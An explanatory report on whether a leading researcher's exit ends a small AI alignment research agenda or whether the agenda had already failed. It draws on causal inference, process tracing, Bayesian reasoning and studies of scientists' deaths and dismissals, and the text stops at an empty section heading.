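# Did the researcher's exit end the alignment agenda, or did the agenda fail first?

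## What is the question, and why is it hard to answer?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that reliably pursue the aims people intend for them. Researchers divide the field into agendas, each with a name, a goal and a list of problems. Some agendas are so small that one person writes most of the papers. If that person moves on and little new work appears, the departure may have ended the agenda, or the agenda may have already failed.

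In a hypothetical case, an agenda yields ten papers a year, and one researcher writes eight of them. She leaves. Two years later, the agenda yields only one paper that year, by someone who had contributed before.

One explanation is that her exit ended the agenda. She chose the problems, trained the newcomers and persuaded the funders, and when she stopped, nobody else was able or willing to take over. The other explanation is that the agenda was already failing. She left because she saw this, and the other contributors stopped after coming to the same view. The two explanations disagree about what would have happened if she had stayed.

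If her exit ended the agenda, it makes sense to find successors for it, and to find them in advance for other agendas that depend on one person. If the agenda failed first, the field does better to drop it, because scientists have the resources to sustain only a limited number of programmes. *What Should We Do in Science?*, an essay on how to choose among programmes, starts from that limit.

### A common cause

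It is disputed whether a researcher's departure contributes to an agenda's decline. The question is hard to answer because both also depend on the agenda's promise, meaning the prospect that further work on it will produce results. Researchers tend to leave work that looks unpromising, and everybody else avoids it for the same reason. Departures and declines would therefore occur together even if no departure ever did any harm.

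Promise is then a confounder, a factor that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, and so can make them look causally linked when they are not. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives a similar example from medicine, in which an undetected disease makes people exercise less and later makes them visibly ill. Because the inactivity appears before the diagnosis, it can look like the cause of the illness. A champion, the person at the centre of an agenda, may likewise sense trouble in the work well before outsiders can. If the departure came first, that rules out the decline as its cause, but the agenda's promise could still have influenced both.

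The standard remedy is to compare similar cases. People who carry lighters get lung cancer more often because smokers carry lighters, and the link disappears among non-smokers. The equivalent here would be to compare many equally promising agendas, some whose champion left and some whose champion stayed, and see which shrank. Nobody can measure promise well enough to do this. An agenda's results so far are a poor substitute, since a new agenda has few successes until somebody develops it.

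People have to rely on perceived promise, which is each person's own estimate, and these estimates are not independent of one another. One commenter on *The field of AI alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that when a pioneering institute more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. An exit can thus drive others away by lowering their opinion of the work. That is an effect of the departure, even if the agenda was sound all along. From outside, it looks much the same as people independently noticing that the agenda was weak.

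Both explanations can also be partly true. The researcher might leave because the agenda is faltering, and her exit might then lead the last contributors to leave some years earlier than they otherwise would have.

### What an agenda is, and who can leave it

An agenda is a named line of alignment research with a stated goal and a set of problems to work on. Usage in the field is looser. LessWrong's *Research Agendas* page includes areas that people merely think would be valuable for others to work on. *Methodology*, which describes how a yearly survey sorted the field's 2025 work into about 70 agendas, says that papers were grouped by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". An agenda defined by its goal and problems can continue after the person who wrote them down leaves. But if an agenda is whatever a certain leader's circle does, the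 leader's exit ends it by definition, and there is nothing left to investigate.

An agenda's champion is the person who leads it and on whom much of its output, direction or recruitment depends. Plenty of alignment work has no champion. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* puts more than 500 full-time staff on "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models by training on their outputs, and describes that agenda as leaderless. Other agendas are much smaller. Gavin, who compiled an earlier index of live agendas and their outputs for 2023, estimated that several had between one and five staff each. The question in this report applies to small agendas, but not to those where the champion is the only staff member, because there is no one else whose work could decline after the champion leaves.

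The champion departs when they stop working on the agenda, whether or not they also leave their employer or the field. This distinction is important, but the word "leaves" in the invented case obscures it.

If the researcher moves to another laboratory but keeps working on the same problems, she has left her employer but not the agenda. Counting the move as a departure would wrongly suggest that the agenda had survived losing her. If she keeps her job but switches topics, she has left the agenda, quite possibly without announcing it, and a list of staff changes would miss her departure. If she gives up alignment research altogether, she leaves every alignment agenda at once. Her exit is then weak evidence against any particular one, since she may have wanted money, rest or a different life.

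Leaving a topic is also ordinary, so it doesn't need a crisis to explain it. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018) sorted individual scientists' papers into topics by their shared references and found that researchers today switch topics more often than their predecessors did.

A researcher's exit also need not be final. *Myth* (2024), a study of open-source software, summarises work by Calefato and colleagues on core developers, the few programmers who do most of the work on a project. In the 18 projects they examined, every core developer took at least one break, 45% stopped contributing for a year or more, and those who abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of returning. Returning to old code is probably easier than returning to an old theory, so these rates may not apply to research. Still, a few months without activity are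 weak evidence that a researcher has left an agenda.

### Four ways to lose promise

The statement that an agenda "lost promise" can mean any of the following:

1. Somebody showed that the approach does not work, by a proof, a counterexample or a failed experiment.
2. Progress stalled: people kept trying, and results stopped coming.
3. Another approach came to look better.
4. The agenda no longer suited this researcher's skills, or the time she thought was left before very capable AI systems arrive.

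Only a refutation or a stall counts directly against the agenda. The other two are facts about the agenda's surroundings or about the researcher.

The case in which the researcher leaves for a better rival agenda is the most open to dispute, and the philosopher Larry Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it helps to classify it. As Fischer explains in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, Laudan thought that acceptance should depend on how many problems a theory has solved and how much they matter, while pursuit should depend on how fast a line of work is making progress. By that rule, an agenda can stop being worth a researcher's time because a rival speeds up, even if nothing inside the agenda has changed. Her move is then reasonable, but the old agenda's problems remain exactly as tractable as they were. If the rival later disappoints, she has a reason to return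 that she would not have if the old agenda had been refuted.

Leaving because of poor fit is even weaker evidence against the agenda, and almost as uninformative as leaving because of illness. A researcher who expects to have ten years left may sensibly drop an agenda that needs thirty, even if a colleague who expects forty could reasonably take it up. But beliefs about the time left spread between colleagues. If the other contributors shorten their estimates too, the same belief causes both her departure and the agenda's decline, and the agenda may still have no known flaw.

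The second explanation, that the agenda failed first, means that the agenda was refuted or had stalled before the researcher left. If she left for a project that excited her more, and her remaining colleagues then drifted away because they lacked direction, her exit ended the agenda, even though she had lost confidence in it relative to the new project.

### Causes from outside

Some events can cause both a researcher's exit and an agenda's failure, however promising the agenda is. If a funder withdraws, the agenda's champion loses their salary, and so do the people who might have carried on the work. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), by an independent researcher, puts funding first among the requirements for such work. If an institution closes, the champion loses their post and the team scatters at the same time. A change in AI systems can also lead everyone to move to new problems at once.

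The rise of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, shows how strong that last pull can be on an individual. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), researchers at two leading machine learning conferences who stayed with their earlier topics were cited less than others who worked on the same topic, in the same year, at the same venue. Topic popularity accounted for only about a fifth of this gap. A topic's decline may therefore be only a small part of a researcher's reason to move on.

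An exogenous departure is one whose cause has nothing to do with the agenda's promise, such as death, illness or the closure of an institution. Such departures help isolate the effect of an exit, but some do so better than others. An illness removes the agenda's champion and leaves the colleagues in place. A closure may remove the colleagues too, and if work on the agenda then stops, that can't be attributed to the loss of the champion alone.

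### What is left after subtraction

Decline is a lasting fall in work on an agenda by people other than the champion. In the invented case, the yearly count drops from ten papers to one, but eight of the nine missing papers are the champion's own. Those eight would be missing once she stopped writing them, even if the agenda were thriving, so they cannot favour either explanation. Everyone else's output fell from two papers a year to one. That is a fall of half, but it is only one paper, and a slow referee could account for it.

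*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happens to small fields of the life sciences when an eminent scientist dies. It excludes every paper that scientist wrote or co-wrote, so that the loss of the scientist's own papers doesn't register as a fall in activity. This also excludes the earlier work of any junior colleague who published only with the scientist, which matters more in a field as small as alignment. If such a colleague starts publishing alone after a researcher leaves, the agenda can appear to grow.

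A researcher's departure and an agenda's decline are separate events, and one can occur without the other. Software projects, for example, sometimes survive the loss of their core developers. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) covers 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Core developers had abandoned 315 of them, and 128 of those (41%) survived because new core developers took over.

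Research areas also decline when nobody has left. In the raw averages of Azoulay and colleagues, activity in a subfield rose, peaked about two years before its leading scientist's death and then fell. Comparison subfields whose leading scientists were still alive followed roughly the same curve around a matched date. Part of this rise and fall may come from the method, since the economists built each subfield around a paper from a fixed window of years before the death. Even so, a decline after a departure is unremarkable until somebody has compared it with similar work whose leader stayed. This caution is especially important in alignment, where Gavin wrote that the live agendas had changed completely within five years.

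Growth in the field can also make a steady agenda look like it is declining. The 2025 survey puts that growth at around 20% a year, which doubles the field in about four years. An agenda whose other contributors keep publishing two papers a year would lose half its share of the field in that time, without any drop in their output.

Renaming also makes the question harder to answer. If people other than an agenda's champion work on its problems, that is uptake, even if they give the work a new name. But uptake under a new name looks like decline to anyone who searches for the old one. Gavin complained that the field has no common knowledge of what researchers have abandoned and why, or of what they have only renamed. A year later, in a comment under *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, the lead of one listed agenda mentioned that the agenda already had a different name, which wasn't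 yet on any public page.

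## What would each explanation lead us to expect?

Asking what would have happened if the champion had stayed relies on a counterfactual theory of causation. The philosopher David Lewis developed the best-known one in 1973. In its simplest form, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Where chance plays a part, the first need only have been much less likely without the second.

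Lewis's theory also requires the past to stay as it was until about the moment of the imagined change. The question is therefore what would have happened if the champion had stayed with the agenda as it stood that month, including any flaws it already had. This excludes what Lewis called backtracking, such as reasoning that she would have stayed only if the work had been going well, and that the agenda would then have survived. Backtracking would make almost any departure from a failing agenda look like the cause of the failure.

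### Four possible outcomes

Greenland, Robins and Pearl call this the counterfactual or potential-outcomes approach, and it has become common in philosophy, statistics and epidemiology. A potential outcome is the result that a given combination of causes would produce, whether or not that combination occurs. In an invented example, people other than the champion publish ten papers a year on an agenda larger than the earlier one. The champion may stay or leave, and the agenda's promise may hold or fall.

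| Papers a year by others | Promise holds | Promise falls |
|---|---|---|
| Champion stays | 10 | 4 |
| Champion leaves | 6 | 3 |

Suppose the agenda becomes less promising and its champion also leaves. Output drops from ten papers to three. If we count the departure first, it accounts for four of the seven lost papers (ten to six), and the loss of promise accounts for the other three (six to three). If we count the loss of promise first, it accounts for six (ten to four), and the departure accounts for only one (four to three). The departure does less damage in the second case because the agenda is already failing and produces fewer papers. The table gives no reason to prefer either order.

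Other fields, such as climate modelling, have the same problem and have adopted conventions for it. The effect of changing one factor in a climate model often depends on which other factors have already changed. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, shows that two of the field's methods are versions of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a factor's effect over every possible order of changes. Applied to the table, the rule attributes 2.5 papers to the departure and 4.5 to the loss of promise.

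Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, argues for keeping the joint effect separate. On that scheme, the departure alone removes four papers, the loss of promise alone removes six, and a joint term subtracts the three papers counted twice. She gives the example of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. If credit depends on the order of counting, whichever ingredient was added last gets all the credit for the pleasure of drinking it. In her study of how often people have partners with the same level of education, the choice of scheme could reverse the sign of one estimate for Romania.

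The separate cells are more useful for a decision than any average. A funder who wonders whether a better offer to the champion would have rescued this agenda should compare four papers a year with three, since keeping her would have preserved one paper a year. A funder who worries about losing the leader of a healthy agenda should compare ten with six. We can observe only two of the cells, the ten papers before and the three after. The four and the six are always estimates, because nobody can rerun an agenda the way Jansma could run a simple climate model under all 16,384 combinations of 14 factors.

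Percentages don't solve this problem. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) uses invented rates of head and neck cancer: 12 cases per 100,000 person-years among people who both smoke and drink, 3 among drinkers who don't smoke and 4 among smokers who don't drink. Among people who do both, smoking accounts for 75% of the cases and drinking for 67%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some cases needed both causes. In the agenda table, the shares add up to less than 100%. Keeping only the champion would have saved one of the seven lost papers (14%), keeping only the promise would have saved three (43%), and saving the other three would have required both.

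Rothman and Greenland also describe yellow shanks, a trait that appears only in fowl that have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, while one who keeps only the susceptible strain and varies the feed will think diet causes it. Likewise, someone who compares equally promising agendas, some with a leader and some without, will find that leaders matter, while someone who looks only at agendas that lost their leaders will find that survival depends on how promising the agenda was. Both findings could be right, but neither would show how to divide the blame in a single case.

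### When either cause would have been enough

The three papers that would have been saved only by keeping both are a case of overdetermination, where either of two causes would have been enough by itself. In the standard example, which appears in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014), an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, and either would start a forest fire. The forest would still burn if only one were removed, so by the simple test of what would have happened otherwise, neither caused the fire.

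Definitions of cause lead to different conclusions. When a match and lightning could each have started a fire, only the two together are a cause on the definition in *Mathematical Explanations* (2024). Halpern reviews a definition he developed with Judea Pearl, on which every voter in an 11–0 election victory is a cause of the result. He adds a measure of responsibility to distinguish this from a close race. It equals 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on this one cause. Each voter in the 11–0 election gets 1/6, because five others would first have to switch sides, while each winning voter in a 6–5 election gets 1. By the same formula, a departure and a refutation that could each have ended an agenda would get 1/2 each. Lewis thought that people have no clear judgements about such cases, and he declined to test his theory on them.

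Yearly totals also can't show exactly how many papers were overdetermined, meaning that either cause alone would have stopped them. Pearce and Greenland (2022) make this point about disease, where the same rates can arise from different mixtures of individual susceptibility. If neither cause ever adds a paper, the table implies that at least three papers were overdetermined, since four plus six exceeds seven by three. But the number could be four, with one further paper that only both causes together would have stopped.

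In pre-emption, unlike overdetermination, only one of the two potential causes produces the effect. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, two assassins aim at a dictator, and one holds his fire when he sees the other pull her trigger. The dictator would have died either way, but only the assassin who fired killed him. Suppose a critic is halfway through a proof that an agenda's central method cannot work. The agenda's champion leaves for family reasons, the contributors scatter, and the critic abandons the proof because nobody is left to read it. The exit ended the agenda, which would have ended anyway once the proof was finished, but no refutation will ever appear in print.

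Sometimes the backup cause is completed, but too late to produce the effect. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's flies through the same spot. A critic who finishes the proof against the agenda a year after the contributors have scattered is in Billy's position. A historian who finds the proof may wrongly conclude that the agenda failed on its merits. It would eventually have done so, but the contributors' departure had already ended it.

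Lewis's later theory suggests that we can tell such causes apart by imagining a small change in each one and checking whether the effect would change too. If Suzy had thrown a little earlier, the bottle would have broken earlier, but a small change in Billy's throw would have made no difference. For an agenda, we would ask whether contributors would have stopped later if the champion had left later.

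An event can also change when something happens without changing whether it happens. In an example from *Causes and Explanations*, heavy April rain delays a forest fire from May to June. The rain is a cause of the fire's timing, but not of the fire itself. Similarly, an exit may explain why an agenda faded in a particular year, even if it would have faded three years later anyway. A case study therefore has to find out both why the contributors stopped when they did and whether the agenda would still be active if the champion had stayed.

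### What to look for

Nobody can observe the missing cells, so the evidence has to come from traces we would expect under each explanation. The table below lists the main ones.

| Observation | If the exit ended the agenda | If the agenda failed first | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort before the exit | Others keep up their pace until they learn she is leaving | Her work and theirs slows before that | Some, though tiredness or a planned exit can also slow work |
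| Stated reasons | Health, family, pay or a new post | Doubts about the approach | Some; silence fits both |
| Published negative results | None before the exit | A counterexample, an impossibility proof or a failed experiment | A lot if one exists; having none fits both |
| Uptake | Little, because nobody is able to lead | Little, because nobody wants to join | Little uptake fits both; successful uptake counts against failure |
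| The champion's next project | Unrelated work | A rival approach to the same goal | Little; a fashionable new topic fits both |
| Fate of open problems | Still open, with few serious attempts | Still open after repeated attempts | Open problems fit both; the record of attempts may not |

A silent exit, no published negative result, little uptake and problems that are still open all fit both explanations. These four observations are also the easiest to collect, since they require only a search that finds nothing. A case study could include all four and still provide hardly any reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

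The lack of a negative result is slight evidence that the agenda didn't fail first, because a failed agenda has some chance of producing one. That chance may be low, since people who give up on an approach often have little reason to write up why.

The level of effort before the researcher's exit seems to be the clearest way to tell the two explanations apart, but the exit should be dated from when her colleagues learned she would leave. If they knew in March that she would leave in December, a slowdown over the summer could be an effect of her leaving.

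### Four tests for a single case

Political scientists who study one-off events, such as a war or an election, weigh traces like these using a method called process tracing. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) defines it as the systematic examination of evidence that can distinguish between explanations, usually evidence about how events unfolded over time. He distinguishes four tests, according to whether an explanation must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to establish it. His running example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which he treats the suspects in a horse trainer's death as rival hypotheses.

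A straw-in-the-wind test is the weakest, because passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for accepting an explanation. In the story, a bill for an expensive dress in the trainer's pocket suggests a motive for fixing a race but is not proof. A comparable clue for an agenda would be that its champion gave fewer talks in her last year. She might have done so because the agenda was in trouble or because she had a new baby. Several such clues can still strengthen an explanation if they all point the same way.

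If the researcher's exit ended the agenda, other people must still have been working on it when they learned that she was leaving. This is a hoop test because evidence that they had all stopped a year earlier would rule the explanation out, but evidence that they were still working on it wouldn't show that her exit stopped them.

Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but failing one weakens it only slightly. Suppose a funder recommends in an internal memo that the whole team's grant be renewed, then withdraws the recommendation in a second memo a week after the researcher resigns, citing her departure. Those memos would strongly support the view that her exit ended the agenda. But most funders don't publish their internal memos, so failing to find any would barely weaken that view.

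A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. For example, dated messages might show that every remaining contributor agreed to stop because of a proof that the method cannot work, before any of them knew the champion was leaving. If they then stopped on the agreed date, her exit could hardly have caused the decision, though a doubter could still say that she might have persuaded them to continue if she had stayed. Collier notes that single tests this strong are rare in social science, and researchers more often get the same result by combining weaker ones. Holmes, for instance, clears two human suspects with hoop tests and only then concludes, from fairly weak clues, that the horse kicked the trainer to death.

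The labels depend on what the investigator already believes. One suspect in the story is a timid man, and the killing was savage. If the investigator believes a timid man could never kill that way, the suspect fails a hoop test and is ruled out. If the investigator thinks it merely unlikely, the man's timidity is a straw in the wind. Similarly, anyone who believes researchers switch approaches only after losing faith will treat a champion's move to a rival approach as close to proof. But researchers often switch topics for ordinary reasons, so it is safer to treat the move as a straw in the wind.

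Collier also discusses auxiliary outcomes, side effects that an explanation would produce if it were true. Holmes infers that the trainer practised on sheep before trying to operate on the horse, and some of the sheep have gone lame. If the agenda collapsed because its champion left, other things she ran should have suffered too, such as a reading group or a mentoring scheme on a different topic. If those continued without her and only the agenda collapsed, the agenda itself was more likely at fault.

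Process tracing in its original form mostly treats rival explanations as mutually exclusive. A 2019 addendum to Collier's article on the method discusses Zaks (2017), who showed that rivals can also be compatible in several ways. So even if an agenda is proven to have had technical problems, its champion's exit may also have harmed it.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

The addendum also recommends Bayesian tools, which replace the four labels with probabilities. For each piece of evidence, the analyst estimates how likely it would be under each of two hypotheses. The ratio of the two estimates is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the starting odds by it gives the updated odds. The hypotheses must exclude each other, so the example below uses two claims about what would have happened if the champion had stayed: the agenda would have declined anyway, or it would have continued. All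 the figures in the example are invented.

| Evidence | Likelihood if it would have declined anyway | Likelihood if it would have continued | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early drop in effort | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| No uptake | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| A negative result | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |

Starting from even odds, multiplying 2.33 × 1.33 × 4 gives odds of about 12.4 to 1, or a probability of about 93%, that the agenda would have declined anyway. The lack of uptake is probably the first thing an outsider would notice, but it changes the odds very little because it is likely under both hypotheses.

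Multiplying all three ratios assumes that, within each hypothesis, one piece of evidence doesn't make another more likely. That assumption is doubtful here, since people may have slowed down because they had seen the negative result. If so, the early drop adds no evidence once the result is known. Its ratio becomes 1, and the odds of decline fall to about 5 to 1, a probability of 84%. The evidence still clearly favours decline, but the chance of being wrong more than doubles, from about 7% to 16%.

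The starting odds matter just as much. Someone who began at 4 to 1 in favour of the agenda continuing would end at about 3 to 1 in favour of decline using all three ratios, but at only 4 to 3 if the early drop added nothing. The absence of a negative result would also have been evidence, with a likelihood of 0.6 under decline and 0.9 under continuation. Combined with the early drop and the lack of uptake, it would move someone who began at even odds to about 2 to 1 in favour of decline.

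The tests fit into the same scheme. A smoking gun is evidence that would almost never turn up if the rival explanation were true, so finding it produces a very large ratio. A hoop test looks for evidence that is nearly certain if the explanation is true, so its absence lowers the explanation's odds much more than its presence raises them. Using numbers also lets two people see where they disagree and argue about that point. For example, one may think a negative result is four times as likely if the agenda was declining, while the other thinks every agenda, healthy or not, produces a few.

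Odds as high as 12 to 1 would not show that the exit was harmless. In the two-by-two table, the agenda declines whether or not the champion stays, but her departure still reduces output by one paper a year. The odds would be just as high in a case of pre-emption, where the exit ended the agenda before another cause could.

### How an exit changes other people's estimates

An exit can make an agenda look less promising simply because fewer results appear. If the champion wrote eight of an agenda's ten papers a year, visible progress falls by four-fifths as soon as she leaves. Contributors who follow Laudan's advice and judge a line of work by its recent rate of progress will conclude that the agenda has nearly stalled. Some will leave, which slows progress further and gives others more reason to stay away.

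Newcomers may also treat the champion's exit as her judgment on the agenda. She knows it better than anybody, and outsiders who can't assess the technical work can still see whether she is doing it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30% of champions of failing agendas leave in a given year, compared with 10% of champions of sound ones. An outsider who starts at even odds and knows only that she left should now think it 3 to 1 that the agenda is failing. If the outsider knows that she left to care for a sick parent, the odds should stay even. A champion who leaves a sound agenda for personal reasons, and doesn't disclose them, can therefore damage it without meaning to.

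The damage grows if people count the same information twice. If a second contributor leaves only because the champion did, that exit adds no information about the work, and the odds should stay at 3 to 1. A newcomer who treats the two exits as independent evidence will instead multiply 3 by 3 and get 9 to 1. After a few more exits of this kind, the agenda can look thoroughly discredited because of one person's decision.

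Given this feedback, contributors who say they left because the agenda seemed hopeless may be sincere, but the champion's exit may still have caused their departure by making the agenda seem hopeless. The figure of six papers a year in the cell where the champion leaves and the agenda stays promising already allows for contributors lost in this way. Comparing only agendas in which outsiders had equally little confidence after the exit would remove part of the exit's effect.

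Evidence of the other contributors' confidence has to date from before they learned of the exit. Grant applications, referee reports and forum posts from that period could show what they thought of the agenda while the researcher was still working on it. Later recollections are less useful, because people who know that she left and that the work then dwindled may wrongly remember having had doubts all along.

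## What happens in other fields when a leader is lost by chance?

A researcher's death in a car crash has nothing to do with her opinion of her research, and such deaths happen in promising and unpromising fields alike. So if fields that lose a leader this way later do worse, on average, than similar fields whose leaders lived, differences in promise can't be the reason. Economists call this a natural experiment because which fields lose a leader is a matter of chance, as if a coin toss had assigned the losses in a designed experiment.

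The comparison fields are essential because fields often shrink even when nobody has left. If papers by other people fall from 20 to 15 a year after a leader dies, but from 20 to 12 in matched fields whose leaders are still alive, the estimated effect of the death is a gain of three papers a year, even though the field shrank. Comparing the two changes this way is called difference-in-differences.

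### 452 deaths in the life sciences

Azoulay and colleagues began with 12,935 academic life scientists who stood out for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while they were still publishing or holding grants. Their median age was 61, and on average they had written 138 papers and received $16.6 million from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. At least 229 died after a long illness and 185 suddenly.

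The economists needed to define each subfield without relying on who had worked with whom, since collaboration was one of the things they wanted to study. They started with every paper a scientist had published as last author in his or her last five years. In the life sciences, the last author is usually the head of the laboratory. An algorithm in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, then found other papers on the same subject by comparing titles, abstracts and keywords chosen by professional indexers. It ignores citations and shared authorship.

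Each of these papers and the papers related to it count as one subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died of pancreatic cancer in 2003, had 12 such subfields. One of them, built around a 1998 paper on how budding yeast forms spores, has 72 related papers. The 452 scientists had 3,076 subfields in total. The subfields are narrow enough that half of all pairs from the same scientist share no papers.

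To find controls for each subfield, the economists chose papers from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, whose last author was an elite scientist of about the same age who was still alive. One of the ten controls for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C. There were 31,142 control subfields in total. Activity in the two groups followed the same path before the deaths. If scientists had tended to die when their subfields were already in unusual trouble, the paths would have separated earlier.

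After a death, total activity by other people rose by about 5.2% relative to the controls, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no change. It combines two opposite movements:

- Papers with at least one former coauthor of the dead scientist fell by 20.7%.
- Papers without any former coauthor rose by 8.6%, a figure that is the same in the working paper and the published article.

Both effects grew over time, and after five years the rise made up for the whole fall. NIH grants followed much the same pattern.

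The 8.6% rise has a larger effect than the 20.7% fall because it applies to many more papers. Former coauthors accounted for only about 11% of activity at the time of death. Out of every 100 papers, 11 would be theirs, and a 20.7% fall removes about two of those. The 8.6% rise applies to the other 89 papers and adds nearly eight.

These rises are relative to the controls. In the raw averages, both groups of subfields were shrinking by then, but those that had lost their leader shrank more slowly.

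The economists could identify only coauthors who worked at an American medical school or had received NIH funding, so they counted many foreign and industrial collaborators as strangers. The same error affects the controls, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups.

### The newcomers and what kept them out

The growth after the scientist's death came mainly from outsiders rather than the scientist's rivals. Azoulay and colleagues report in the working paper that papers by established scientists with no earlier work in any of the star's subfields rose by about 12%, while papers by those who had already published heavily there did not rise. Most of the newcomers were experienced researchers from other areas. Their total output didn't increase, so they seem to have given up some of their earlier work to enter the subfield.

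The newcomers worked on central questions in the subfield, but they brought ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that cited earlier work in it did not rise. The gains were largest among the most cited papers, at about 38% for the top 1%, and there was no clear change in the least cited quarter.

If an agenda is a goal and a set of problems, many of these subfields survived their leaders, though partly with new methods.

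Only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH grant panel in their last five years, and only three had edited a journal, so control of money and journals probably doesn't explain why outsiders had stayed away. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in her own subfield. To test this, they split the subfields at the median of several measures. The table converts their estimates into percentage changes in papers by people who had never worked with the star.

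| Measure | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Star's NIH funding | +1% | +18% |
| Star's citations | +4% | +13% |
| How closely related the subfield's papers were | +22% | +7% |
| Star's coauthors on NIH grant panels | +14% | −8% |
| Share of the subfield's papers from the last five years | +14% | +7% |

In each row, only the larger rise is clearly distinguishable from zero. The two rows on relatedness and grant panels cover only the subfields of the more cited stars. The pattern fits the idea that a famous leader deters newcomers, and that her surviving colleagues can continue to do so. Still, these are correlations, because how closely knit or well connected a subfield was did not depend on chance, even if the deaths may have. Some of the differences between halves are also too imprecise to be certain.

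The last row shows that subfields that had been less active in the years before the leader's death gained more newcomers, relative to their controls, than busier ones did. A slowdown under one leader may therefore mean that people with different ideas have stayed away, rather than that the problems are no longer worth working on.

### Sudden and expected deaths

An expected death is a weaker natural experiment than a sudden one because a scientist who knows she is dying can choose successors, hand over projects and recommend people for grants. Azoulay and colleagues call this "intellectual estate planning", but they state in the published article that their core results hold for both kinds of death.

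The headline 8.6% rise in papers by people who had never worked with the star depends heavily on expected deaths, which are the less clean half of the data. The appendix to the Azoulay and colleagues working paper reports a rise of 13.7% after expected deaths. After sudden deaths the estimate was only 2.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7% to +13%. The difference between the two estimates could itself be due to chance.

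Whether a death was expected or sudden made little difference to the number of highly influential papers. The number of papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 40% after expected deaths and 36% after sudden ones. The difference in total papers between the two groups came from less cited work.

This report defines decline by the total amount of work by others, so the result for sudden deaths matters most. That result gives little reason to think that strangers enter the field in large numbers after a leader dies, and no sign that they leave. Even the bottom of the interval is a fall of 7%, far from a collapse.

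These results are averages over many subfields, both healthy and failing, and some may have collapsed while others flourished. The deaths let us estimate the average difference between the two rows of the earlier two-by-two table, where the champion stays or leaves, but not how that difference varies with promise. We can use the results to set reasonable starting odds for a new case, but not to determine what happened in it.

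### What the colleagues lose

The fall among former coauthors is better supported, because an earlier study found a similar effect using only sudden deaths. In *Superstar Extinction*, a 2008 working paper published in a journal in 2010, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang identified 248 elite life scientists who died at 67 or younger while still active in research. They excluded the 136 whose deaths colleagues could have anticipated. The other 112 had 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools, and the economists compared nearly all of them with similar coauthors of scientists who were still alive.

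After a star's death, the coauthors' output fell by 5% to 8%, with each paper weighted by how often other researchers cite its journal. The fall became statistically clear only after three or four years, and output did not recover. The economists suggest that the delay occurred because it takes time to use up the star's last ideas and because NIH grants usually run for three to five years. If grief alone had caused the fall, output would probably have dropped sooner and then recovered.

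The loss of a partner in current projects doesn't explain much of this either. On average, the coauthors had last published with the star about nine years before the death, and the closest collaborators did not suffer significantly more than casual ones. The fall was also no steeper for former students or for coauthors of stars with connections to grant panels. It was steeper for coauthors who worked on topics similar to the star's, and for coauthors of heavily cited stars. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas, although they admit that their tests don't cover every way a star might create opportunities for others.

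*Superstar Extinction* counts everything the coauthors wrote, while the later study counts only their papers in the dead scientist's subfields, where their output fell by 20.7%. The samples also differ, but the gap between the results suggests that many coauthors moved to other subjects rather than stopping work. An agenda can lose its remaining contributors this way even if all of them stay productive.

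According to MIT News, *Superstar Extinction* had already raised the possibility that when one circle of colleagues shrinks, another slowly grows to replace it. The later study of subfields could test this because it also counted researchers outside the original circle.

Political dismissals, like deaths, can remove researchers for reasons that have little to do with the promise of their work. In 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities. Some departments lost many of their best scientists, while others lost nobody. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Fabian Waldinger compared physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts in both kinds of department. He found no evidence that losing colleagues in their own department made them less productive, even when those colleagues were outstanding.

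Losing scientists did reduce the output of whole departments. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger estimated that losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and that the effect lasted for decades. Wartime bombing that destroyed 10% of its buildings lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily. The lasting decline is compatible with the remaining scientists working as well as before, because a department's total output drops when it loses its best scientists.

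Waldinger's result for individuals also agrees with *Superstar Extinction*, which found that the damage depended more on sharing ideas than on sharing a building. The dismissals are a somewhat less clean experiment than sudden deaths, because some Nazi physicists were hostile to modern theoretical physics as well as to the people doing it. But the dismissals resemble ordinary departures in that many of the scientists were still alive and working abroad, where former colleagues could read their papers and sometimes write to them.

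### When a result fails and the people stay

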